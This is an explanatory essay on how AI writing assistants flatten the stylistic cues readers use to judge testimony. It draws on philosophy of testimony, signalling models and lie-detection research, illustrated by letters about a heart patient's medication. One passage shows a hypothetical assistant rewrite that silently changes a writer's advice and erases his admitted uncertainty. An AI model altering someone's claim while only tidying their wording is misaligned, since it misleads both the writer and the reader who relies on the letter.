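# Uniform AI writing style and the cues people use to judge testimony

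## Judging a speaker whose claims cannot be checked

Most of what people know about history, medicine or other people's lives comes from what others have said or written, and few people have the time or training to check it. People who cannot check a claim tend to judge the person making it, and readers do this partly by the prose. AI writing assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now give very different writers much the same polished style, so readers may be losing some of the cues that helped them tell writers apart.

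Suppose a seventy-year-old man's doctor has found that he has an irregular heartbeat. His next appointment is weeks away, so he asks the readers of a patients' newsletter whether he should start taking a blood-thinning drug. Two readers write back. Whitlock urges him to start, in tidy paragraphs with the right medical terms. Dunne tells him to wait, in a blunt note with several spelling mistakes. Both mention long experience with heart patients. The man cannot run a trial and could not follow the published ones, and he will have to choose before he finds out who was right.

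Both letters are testimony, because each writer tells the man that something is so and expects him to believe it on the writer's word. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady, which requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. By that definition a quack's letter is not testimony, and the man would have to decide whether a writer was competent before he knew whether the letter was testimony. Elizabeth Fricker prefers a broad definition that doesn't restrict the subject matter or the speaker's relation to it.

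Whitlock could fail him by being wrong about the drug, or by knowing the truth and writing something else. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write that a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it with this particular audience. Sincerity, or saying what one believes or feels, is central to benevolence in this sense. An informant may have either quality in some situations and not in others. In their example, one can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. A reader who treats good spelling as a sign of honesty is confusing competence with benevolence.

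### Reasons to trust, or trust by default

Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony in the end. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer has a presumptive right to believe, which lasts until a defeater turns up, meaning a reason to think the report false or probably false. (Some of them add that a speaker, in telling, gives an assurance, which is a different thing from evidence.)

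David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted 1910) is the starting point for the reductionist view of testimony. Hume argued that nobody can perceive a necessary link between a report and a fact. People trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, that memory is fairly tenacious and that liars feel shame when caught. Trust should therefore rise and fall with experience. Hume counted a witness's manner among the grounds for suspicion, along with contradiction between witnesses, doubtful character and an interest in what they affirm. He distrusted testimony given "with hesitation, or on the contrary, with too violent asseverations". He was also wary of good delivery, writing that eloquence at its highest pitch "leaves little room for reason or reflection".

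Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest reductionism. She grants that nobody could confirm the reliability of testimony in general without relying on testimony, since children acquire their language and their picture of the world through trust. But she holds that a hearer needs only grounds for thinking this speaker trustworthy about this utterance. One argument for a presumptive right to trust is that people gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker rejects the premise about confirmation, and calls the presumptive right an "epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

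On her account, the hearer has to confirm that the speaker is trustworthy. To a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about P on an occasion if P would be true were the speaker to assert it then. It is not enough that either the speaker does not assert P or P is true, because anyone who already knew P would know that this condition held while knowing nothing about the speaker. Trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker, and evidence for it has to be separate, except by fluke, from evidence for the claim. A stylistic cue is a feature of a text's wording, apart from what the text claims, that readers use to judge the writer. If such a cue is evidence of anything, it is evidence of this separate kind.

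In 1764, Thomas Reid held that God gave people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the principles of veracity and credulity. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates credulity as a rule to accept others' assertions, with exceptions. Children follow the rule without limit, and adults learn what should override it, though there is no reason to think they all learn the same things. Coady, Reid's best-known modern heir, argues that almost nobody has checked enough history, medicine or biology at first hand to establish that testimony is reliable, and that anyone who tries will soon be using one person's word to check another's.

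Reductionists have trouble with the three-year-old who believes her parents, and with the traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel and seems right to believe the answer. The anonymous blogger is a problem for non-reductionists, as is Jennifer Lackey's case in which aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, reporting that tigers have eaten their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the report or to accept it, and believing it seems foolish.

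For a reductionist, Whitlock's command of the vocabulary can be part of the reader's case for believing him, and without some evidence of that general sort the reader ought not to believe him. A non-reductionist lets the reader believe a letter before noticing anything about its style. Cues then matter mainly as warnings, when a salesman's gushing or a muddled paragraph cancels that initial right to believe. If every letter came in one style, the reductionist's reader would lose grounds for belief and should believe less, while a reader who trusts by default would lose warnings and go on believing with less protection.

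In practice the gap is narrower, because some non-reductionists also require hearers to watch for defeaters. Philosophers on both sides have assumed that a speaker's manner can reveal insincerity. In *Deception detection research*, Graham collects passages in which Fricker, Lackey, Sanford Goldberg and others say this, and he argues that the experiments refute them. The philosophers' examples are mostly of people talking face to face, with cues such as averted eyes and awkward pauses. Someone reading a letter has only the wording to judge by.

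### Epistemic vigilance

The discussion so far concerns what hearers are entitled to do, but Sperber and colleagues address what they actually do. They argue that people have a suite of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, that guard against the risk of being misinformed by others. They consider competence the smaller part of the problem. Other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we do not, so relying on their competence even blindly might well benefit us. Honesty is a harder problem because speaker and hearer want different things from the exchange. The hearer wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better. Since people keep communicating anyway, they must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

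Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but each watches where the others are going, mostly without being aware of it, and watches more closely when somebody lurches.

Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that people first accept what they read and examine it only afterwards, if at all. Participants saw statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005)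 ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. That seems a fair answer to Gilbert, and it suggests that a man deciding about his own heart will read his two letters with some care.

But adjusting one's trust to the topic, the audience and the occasion takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. Willis and Todorov (2006) showed participants photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Quick and unhurried ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.69 for attractiveness and 0.52 for competence. These correlations do not measure whether either impression was accurate. People reading a letter cannot see the writer's face, but they may well judge the writer just as quickly from the prose.

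In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defends, against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, the claim that speakers' honesty results largely from hearers' vigilance. If so, the cues readers use also affect writers, who have one less reason to take care when their carelessness no longer shows.

### Goldman's five sources

With two letters that conflict, a default right to believe does not help. The man may have some initial right to believe Whitlock and some to believe Dunne, but he cannot be entitled to believe both at once, so what he can find out about each of them has to decide. This is the problem that Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets himself. His novice has no opinions in the field that he is willing to rely on, and so cannot score the experts against what he already knows, as one scientist can score another. Even the critical *No Trespassing! Abandoning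 the Novice/Expert Problem* concedes that working out the medical question for himself is an unpromising alternative, given the edge that training gives the experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence on which a novice might draw:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including the credentials they have earned;
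- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but a novice seems unable to tell which of an expert's past answers were right. His solution is that a layman may be unable to answer a question at one time but find it easy at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on the day will be able to see for themselves. An expert's interests also matter, and are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

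Agreement is trickier than it looks. Suppose X asserts a claim H and Y then agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

If Y would follow X eight times in ten whether or not X was right, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers. Similarly, if ten correspondents had all taken their answer from one AI assistant without thinking about it further, their agreement would add no evidence beyond the assistant's answer.

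Goldman treats a speaker's manner as part of the evidence a novice can get from experts' arguments, but gives it little weight. A novice can seldom gain what Goldman calls direct justification from an expert's argument, because most of its premises are "esoteric", meaning that he cannot assess them. He may still gain indirect justification by inferring from the way someone argues that she probably knows more. The best evidence for this is what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, where one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other never rebuts hers. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest that she knows the subject, but Goldman thinks such signs are far more tenuous, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where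 there is a lucrative market for it.

On Goldman's account, most of the evidence a novice can use would remain even if all prose became identical. That helps a reader who is willing to look Whitlock and Dunne up in a professional register, or to find out whether either of them sells a remedy. A reader who reads only the letters has less to go on than Goldman's novice watching a debate, because Whitlock and Dunne have not read each other and so neither rebuts the other. That reader ends up giving manner more weight than Goldman would allow.

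### The cues, and what an assistant does to them

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus calls this use of a speaker's manner "plausibility of style". Someone who can write like a physicist has probably spent time learning physics, which gives a reader some reason to believe her. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call proficiency in the language of a field "interactional expertise". A person can have it without much real knowledge of the field, but people usually learn some of the substance along with the language.

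Vocabulary is one cue among several, and most of them can be read in more than one way.

| Cue | What readers usually take it to show | What it can suggest instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Competence: education, clear thinking, command of the subject | The polish of a salesman or a coached witness |
| Precise vocabulary | Competence: time spent among people who know the field | Jargon put on to impress |
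| Hedging | Competence and sincerity: the writer knows where her knowledge stops, and admits it | Ignorance or evasion, as with Hume's hesitant witness |
| Idiosyncrasy | Sincerity: the words and the thought are the writer's own | Lack of training |
| Error | Lack of competence: little schooling, or carelessness | Sincerity: nobody has rehearsed or vetted this |
| Signs of effort | Sincerity: the writer cares about the matter or the reader | A need to persuade |

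Signs of effort are the clearest example of a costly signal, which is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to produce.

Assistant prose, the default style of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their like, is correct, courteous and even in tone. It tends to open by acknowledging the reader, to set benefits against risks in balanced clauses, to qualify in general terms and to close with an offer of more help. Suppose that Dunne's note ran like this:

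> Dont start the blood thinner yet is what I'd say. I did 22 yrs on a cardiac ward and Ive seen bleeds you wouldnt believe, tho mostly in people older than you, and I honestly dont know how it goes with your kidneys. Ask them whats your score, the stroke one, I forget the letters.

An assistant, asked to tidy it up, might return this:

> Thank you for sharing your situation. While blood thinners can play an important role in reducing the risk of stroke, it is essential to weigh this benefit against the potential for bleeding, particularly in light of your kidney function. Drawing on my extensive experience in cardiac care, I would recommend discussing your stroke risk score with your physician before making a decision. Please do not hesitate to reach out with any further questions.

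The rewritten version no longer has the spelling mistakes or shows that Dunne forgot the name of the score. His twenty-two years on a ward have become "extensive experience", which anyone could write. His admission that he does not know about the kidneys now reads like a considered point about them. The advice has also softened from "don't" to "discuss", so the rewording has changed his claim as well as his style.

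Writing in 2023 and 2024 about chatbots' own answers, Magnus argues that they break the usual link between sounding expert and being expert because they are indifferent to truth. A letter that a person signs can raise the same problem without that indifference. An assistant that got every medical fact right would still give Dunne a vocabulary much like Whitlock's, so Dunne's vocabulary would no longer indicate what Dunne had learned on the ward. If Whitlock used the same assistant, the man would have two courteous, well-organised letters that made conflicting claims about the drug but otherwise sounded much alike.

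## How a feature of style carries information and how it stops doing so

If Whitlock and Dunne both send AI-assisted letters, the man with the irregular heartbeat loses whatever he could have learned from their own prose. How much he loses depends on how often experts write polished prose and how often other people do.

Suppose that 30% of the people who answer medical questions in the newsletter are experts. Without assistants, 80% of the experts write polished letters, and so do 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how much more often it appears among writers who have a quality than among those who lack it. For polish as a sign of expertise, it is

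P(polished | expert) / P(polished | not expert) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Bayes' rule, which is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds that a writer is an expert start at 30 to 70. A polished letter raises them to 120 to 70, or a 63% chance. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 letters, 24 are polished and from experts, and 14 are polished and from others, so experts wrote 24 of the 38 polished letters, or 63%. An unpolished letter has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, which lowers the chance of expertise to about 10%. If Dunne's story about the cardiac ward is true, he is one of the experts whom readers would misjudge by this cue.

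How impressive or rare the polish is makes no difference. If 80% of both groups wrote polished letters, the ratio would be 1 and the man's estimate would still be 30% after reading one.

The cue's overall value is how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty, averaged over polished and unpolished letters. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Before he opens a letter, the man has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether its writer is an expert. Seeing whether the letter is polished removes about 0.24 bits on average.

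### Why only some writers take the trouble

Anyone can try to write well, so something must explain why experts are more likely to do it than non-experts. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave economists their standard explanation for this kind of difference, using education as its main example. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see other characteristics. Spence uses "indices" for those the applicant cannot change and "signals" for those the applicant can change by spending time, effort or money. Prose style is a signal in this sense because writers can change it with effort.

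In his numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive. The employer believes that applicants with at least *y\** of education are worth 2 and the others are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Since pay rises only at *y\**, every applicant chooses either no education or exactly *y\**.

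The less productive applicants skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** has to be more than 1. The more productive ones get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** has to be less than 2. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, education raises anyone's wage by 1 but costs the less productive 1.5 and the more productive 0.75, so only the more productive get it. The employer then finds that the educated hires are worth 2 and has no reason to change the rule. Spence calls the employer's beliefs in such a case self-confirming.

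Education works as a costly signal in Spence's model because it costs less for more productive applicants. Stafford notes in *When trusted signals collapse* that evolutionary theory sets the same condition for reliable signals between animals. If education cost all applicants the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. If applicants could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not deter the less productive, and three would be too expensive for everyone.

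Now suppose both costs fall to a tenth of what they were. The same two inequalities then put the threshold between 10 and 20. Education could still separate the two groups, but only if the employer demanded about ten times as much of it. That may be possible with years of study, but once a letter has no spelling mistakes, its spelling cannot get any better. If even the most polished letter is worth the effort for weaker writers, no threshold will keep them out, and if polish takes no effort, they will all send one.

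An employer may keep asking for a signal after it stops carrying information. Spence describes equilibria in which everyone meets a requirement and nobody learns anything from it. Suppose 30% of applicants are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1. If the employer pays the average, 1.3, to those who meet the requirement and 1 to those who don't, everyone will meet it as long as doing so costs them less than the 0.3 they would lose by refusing. Cheaper signals make this easier to sustain, which may be one reason employers would still ask for cover letters that told them nothing.

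Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true, and the hearer cannot verify it. The bare claim "I am an expert" is cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and hearer want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver which house is hers. It is much less useful when the speaker gains from a false belief, and if anyone can produce polished writing without effort, polish gives a reader little more information than the bare claim. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a freelance market in which written applications carried no signal, and employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often.

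Losing a costly signal can benefit the people who had to send it. With equal numbers in Spence's two groups and no signalling, everyone would earn 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the more productive earn 1.25 after paying for their education, and the less productive earn 1. Both groups would be better off without the signal, though the more productive might not be if they were a small minority.

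### Three ways for a cue to fail

Suppose the newsletter's correspondents get an assistant that always produces polished prose. What the man can still learn depends on who uses it.

| Who uses the assistant | Polished letters among experts and others | Likelihood ratio of polish | Chance that a polished writer is an expert | Chance that an unpolished writer is an expert | Information in the cue |
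|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% and 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% | 0.24 bits |
| Half of each group | 90% and 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% | 0.07 bits |
| Everybody | 100% and 100% | 1 | 30% | No such letters | 0 |
| 20% of experts, 80% of others | 84% and 84% | 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 20% of experts, 90% of others | 84% and 92% | 0.91 | 28% | 46% | 0.01 bits |

The cue may stop varying. When half of each group uses the assistant, a polished letter raises the chance that its writer is an expert only from 30% to 39%. An unpolished letter is still as strong evidence against expertise as before, because the assistant has removed half of the unpolished letters from each group and left the ratio between the groups unchanged. But only 31 of every 100 letters are now unpolished, down from 62. As use spreads equally through both groups, unpolished letters disappear, and polish stops providing any information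 about expertise.

A cue can also keep varying after it stops tracking the quality. If 20% of experts and 80% of others use the assistant, 16% of the letters in each group are still unpolished. The man still sees good and bad writing, and may well believe he is learning something from the difference, but the chance that the writer is an expert is 30% either way. This failure seems easier to miss than uniform writing, because the letters still differ.

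If more than 80% of the others use the assistant while use among experts stays at 20%, the cue reverses, and polish counts against the writer. With these figures, use must be very lopsided for that to happen, since even if no experts used the assistant, more than three-quarters of the others would have to.

Uneven use of the assistant can also make a cue more informative. If half of the experts used it and nobody else did, 90% of experts and 20% of others would write polished letters. The chance that a writer is an expert would then rise to 66% if the letter is polished and fall to 5% if it is not.

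All these calculations assume that the reader knows who uses the assistant. If half of each group uses it, a reader who has not heard of it will still treat a polished writer as 63% likely to be an expert, when the true figure is 39%. To be right, he has to discount polish, meaning give it less weight than before. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) found that reviewers for one machine-learning conference have done something like this with elaborate vocabulary.

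### Muddled information

In the newsletter example, what readers think of polish doesn't affect whether people use the assistant. Real writers polish more when readers reward it. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study senders who differ in their natural actions and their gaming ability. A sender's natural action is what she would do if nobody were judging her by it, and her gaming ability is how easily she can go beyond that action. Frankel and Kartik find that as manipulation becomes easier or the stakes rise, what senders do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

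A simple version appears in Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. The sender's observed action is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is her natural action, *γ* is her gaming ability, *m* is how easily anyone can manipulate the action, and *β* is the weight the reader gives it. Take two writers whose natural letters would score 7 and 4 for polish, with gaming abilities of 1 and 4, and let *m* be 1. If the reader gives polish full weight, both send letters that score 8, and he cannot tell them apart. If he gives it half the weight, they score 7.5 and 6.

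The reader's reliance on a cue therefore helps make it less informative. If the two writers were equally able to game the cue, both scores would rise by the same amount and the reader could subtract it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) makes the same point about senders judged on several features at once. Each sender distorts a feature in proportion to her ability to distort it, so the harm depends on whether that ability differs between people. The employer in Spence's model avoids this problem because a single hidden trait, productivity, determines how much education people get, whereas one visible score cannot reveal two traits that vary separately.

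Frankel and Kartik distinguish two degrees of discounting. In their illustration, a reader who has seen only letters from before the gaming began would give the cue a weight of 1. As writers respond, he revises the weight until it settles at 0.7, which is the weight the letters then support. He would judge writers more accurately if he could commit to 0.6, because they would game the cue less. The letters would then support a weight of about 0.75, so he would be ignoring some good evidence, but that loss would be smaller than the gain from reduced gaming.

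This kind of commitment helps only a reader whose habits writers adjust to, such as a search engine or a very large employer. The man with two letters should use his best estimate. A bank with many competitors is in much the same position, because its rivals would gain at its expense if it deliberately underused credit data.

Gaming does not always make a cue worse. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, either as a school accountability exam with little at stake for them or as an admission exam for leading universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, which fits the idea that wealthy students had prepared for it. Yet scores on the admission exam were more informative about how students later did in college, perhaps because willingness or ability to prepare also helps there. Similarly, a reader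 might learn something from a writer's skill with an AI assistant if the job requires that skill.

### Models of AI-assisted signalling

Several theory papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI assistance. Much of the disagreement between them comes from different assumptions about whom the assistance helps.

In the model that Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) present in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, AI can lead readers to make more mistakes or fewer. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, her expertise, the boost she gets from AI, and chance. The result depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more than others. Readers make more mistakes than they did without AI if the boost varies from person to person but has little to do with expertise, and fewer if experts gain much more than others. Readers could also do better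 if experts gained so much less that weak pitches became a sign of expertise (the reversed cue again), but Cowgill and colleagues think this is less likely.

In their model, AI makes pitches more alike in quality only if the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI is below minus half the variance of the boost. Weaker senders must therefore gain much more than stronger ones. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, pitches become both more varied and less informative, so convergence between writers is not a reliable measure of how much information readers have lost.

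Their experiments, run in 2023, had 343 people write pitches to employers or investors. Each person wrote about a field they knew and one they did not, first unaided and then with ChatGPT. On average, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about who was an expert by the equivalent of 4–9%. Among senders from countries where English is not a main language, however, experts gained more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. The evaluators knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help. The man with two letters doesn't know whether either had such help, so his errors could be larger.

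*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) makes the strongest case for giving up on written materials. In its model, an employer sees each applicant's record and can ask for a report, such as a cover letter or take-home assignment, which applicants can inflate with effort. As applicants with the same record differ more in how easily they can inflate a report, the best hiring rule gets closer to ignoring reports and relying on the record. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse". Frankel and Kartik had shown something similar for rules that give each feature a fixed weight, and Qian and Yu prove it for every possible rule, including those that hire partly by lottery.

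A good report becomes hard to interpret when applicants differ widely in their ability to manipulate it, for example when that ability goes from being spread between 1 and 2 to being spread between 1 and 101. If it instead moves to between 100 and 101, everyone can inflate a report more easily, but applicants differ no more than before, so the shared improvement does not cause the collapse by itself. While the spread is finite, Qian and Yu find some use for reports in a two-track rule, which admits people with strong records directly and lets some of the others qualify by report. The share of places filled by report shrinks as the spread grows.

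Qian and Yu's proof assumes that, among applicants with the same record, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to skill at the job. Their example is surgeons, whose ability to polish a résumé with AI need not reflect how well they operate. The assumption is harder to accept for jobs that are mostly writing. Qian and Yu also mention evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, but their model leaves this effect out.

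Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, assume the opposite, that everyone is equally able to use AI. In their model, workers can buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. In one equilibrium, employers still learn exactly how able each worker is, but less able workers buy output, so more able workers must submit more to stay ahead of them. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy nothing and work harder than they would without it. When the output has no value of its own, as with student exercises, no worker gains from access to AI in this equilibrium. If workers can also sell their own output and AI is cheap, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

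In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models an employer who, as in Spence's example, can always ask for a better application because quality has no ceiling. Even so, the employer may fail to tell able senders from weak ones. Over some range, a weak sender with AI can improve an application with less effort than an able sender working by hand, so the employer can't infer ability from a slightly better application. The able sender has to produce a much better one to stand out. If the effort outweighs the value of recognition to her, she sends the same application as everybody else. In other equilibria, only some of the weak senders send the same application as she does and the rest reveal themselves, so the employer learns a little. With enough evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, the employer can again fully distinguish able senders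 from weak ones.

In the newsletter example, the reversal came from an assumption about who used the assistant. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) derives a reversal from people's choices. In its model, applicants either study a field deeply or use AI to write papers without understanding it. Recruiters see how many papers each applicant has and whether they passed an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes, and some of the others pass by luck. High-potential applicants produce many papers either way, while medium-potential ones do so only with AI.

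When papers alone do not justify hiring someone, the game has four possible equilibria. Recruiters may hire nobody, everyone who passes the interview, only those who pass with many papers, or only those who pass with few. In the last case, medium-potential applicants study deeply and high-potential ones use AI. An applicant who passes with many papers must then be an AI user who got lucky. No high-potential applicant gains by studying, because she would still have many papers and recruiters would still reject her.

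More than one of these equilibria can exist under the same conditions, so the model does not predict whether a long publication list will help or hurt. The reversed equilibrium also requires that applicants cannot hide their papers. In practice, they could leave some off the list, and a letter-writer whose polished prose counted against him could ask an AI assistant to add a few spelling mistakes.

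## How accurate and how fair the old cues were

The newsletter example assumed that experts write polished letters four times as often as other people. If the true ratio is closer to 1, the man loses little information about expertise when everyone's prose is alike. And if polish mostly reflects having gone to a good school or grown up speaking English, he may judge his correspondents more fairly without it.

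### Telling lies from truths

Most of the evidence on sincerity comes from experiments in which some people tell truths and lies and others try to say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of these experiments, with 24,483 judges assessing strangers without special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the truths and caught 47% of the lies.

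The judges also believed 53% of the lies, so a verdict of "truthful" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If half of all messages are lies, that verdict raises the chance that a message is true from 50% to 54%. The judges' verdicts removed less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.24 bits for polish in the newsletter example.

Most of these judges were watching or listening. In experiments comparing media, judges did about as well with transcripts as with sound recordings or video with sound, and worst with silent video. But a transcript records speech, while a letter-writer has time to revise. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did slightly worse when senders had prepared their messages.

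People seem to fail at catching lies partly because they look for the wrong signs and partly because there are few right ones. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact, though that doesn't make it true. The standard survey of the signs themselves, a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates for 158 cues and found that many had only a weak link with lying, or none. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that even some of the stronger effects in this literature may be greatly inflated, because studies were small and null results often went unpublished.

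But that survey may be a poor guide to letters. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* points out that all but four of the survey's studies date from 1970 to 1997, when researchers mostly studied nonverbal behaviour and lies about emotions. It argues that what people say about events in their own lives does contain valid cues. Psychologists who look for such cues often count details of time, place and sensation, on the theory that real memories contain more of them than invented ones. Dunne's "22 yrs on a cardiac ward" is roughly this kind of detail, and the assistant's rewrite removed it.

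*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) provides the closest evidence on wording. It is a meta-analysis of 79 linguistic cues from 44 studies that used software to search for signs of lying. Liars used more negative emotional language and showed more signs of mental strain, but the overall effect was small, and it varied with the kind of event, the liar's motivation and several other conditions. Liars expressed no more uncertainty than truth-tellers. So when Dunne writes that he doesn't know about the kidneys, the man has no good reason to suspect him of lying, even though Hume treated a witness's hesitation as grounds for suspicion.

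Readers may also miss cues that are there. *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* describes work by Masip and colleagues in which people judging written messages did no better than chance until the researchers told them which kinds of words mattered. Their accuracy then rose to 68%. An assistant that rewrites a letter is likely to change many of those words, so it could remove cues that a trained reader would have used, though it seems an untrained reader would lose almost nothing.

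### Judging competence from prose

We can learn little about competence from these experiments, because the senders all knew the truth and the judges only had to decide whether they were telling it. A person can start lying mid-paragraph without any change in education or vocabulary, but learning cardiology takes years of reading and writing about it. We would therefore expect prose to be a better guide to what people know than to whether they are honest.

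Pennebaker and King reported in 1999 that students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments tended to have higher SAT scores and exam grades. Herzenstein and co-authors found that published studies that failed to replicate were written more vaguely and had more marks of persuasion, such as positive language. Both results suggest that the likelihood ratio for some features of prose was not 1, but neither gives a ratio that the man could apply to his letters.

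Whether readers use such features well is a separate question. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that this backfires. In the first, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, while others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

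Replacing words by rule can make any prose worse, so Oppenheimer also tested replacing long words with shorter ones. When he did this to a sociology dissertation abstract, readers' average rating of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale. Other students read one of two translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler one thought the author more intelligent, whether or not they knew he was Descartes.

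Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers treat ease of reading as a sign of the author's intelligence. To test this, he printed one essay in an awkward italic font, and the author's rating fell from 4.50 to 4.04. He then printed another on a printer that was low on toner. This time readers could see why the page was hard to read, and they rated the author 5.0, compared with 4.0 from readers of a clean copy. They had apparently overcorrected for the toner.

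All five experiments found effects in the direction Oppenheimer predicted, but the evidence is limited. The participants were all Stanford students, and only 27 took part in the toner experiment. The font result reaches the usual level of significance only in a one-tailed test. For the admissions essays, the reported F-statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. The correlation between complexity and rejection in the same data is significant. Oppenheimer also warns that specialists may find jargon easy to read and may distrust a writer who avoids it.

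Pennebaker and King's students chose their own long words, while most of Oppenheimer's came from a thesaurus, so the results don't quite show that readers use a good cue backwards. Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that readers were partly rating how easy the text was to read. Assistant prose is easy to read, so it should make almost anyone seem more intelligent, at least until readers begin to attribute that ease to the assistant. If the toner experiment is any guide, they may then overcorrect.

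### Whose credibility suffers

Readers who judge competence by prose may repeatedly make the same mistake about the same people, whereas random mistakes would be spread over all writers. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who wrote about gullibility) introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for giving a speaker less credit than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, adds that someone whose word others dismiss also loses the chance to contribute to shared knowledge.

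Suppose a third reader, Han, answers the man's question. She is a cardiologist whose first language is Korean, and her letter leaves out "the" in several places. If the man discounts it because he thinks foreigners make poor doctors, he does her a testimonial injustice. He might instead discount it only because he has noticed that the experts he usually reads don't make these mistakes. That would be an honest error, but Han would lose just as much credibility.

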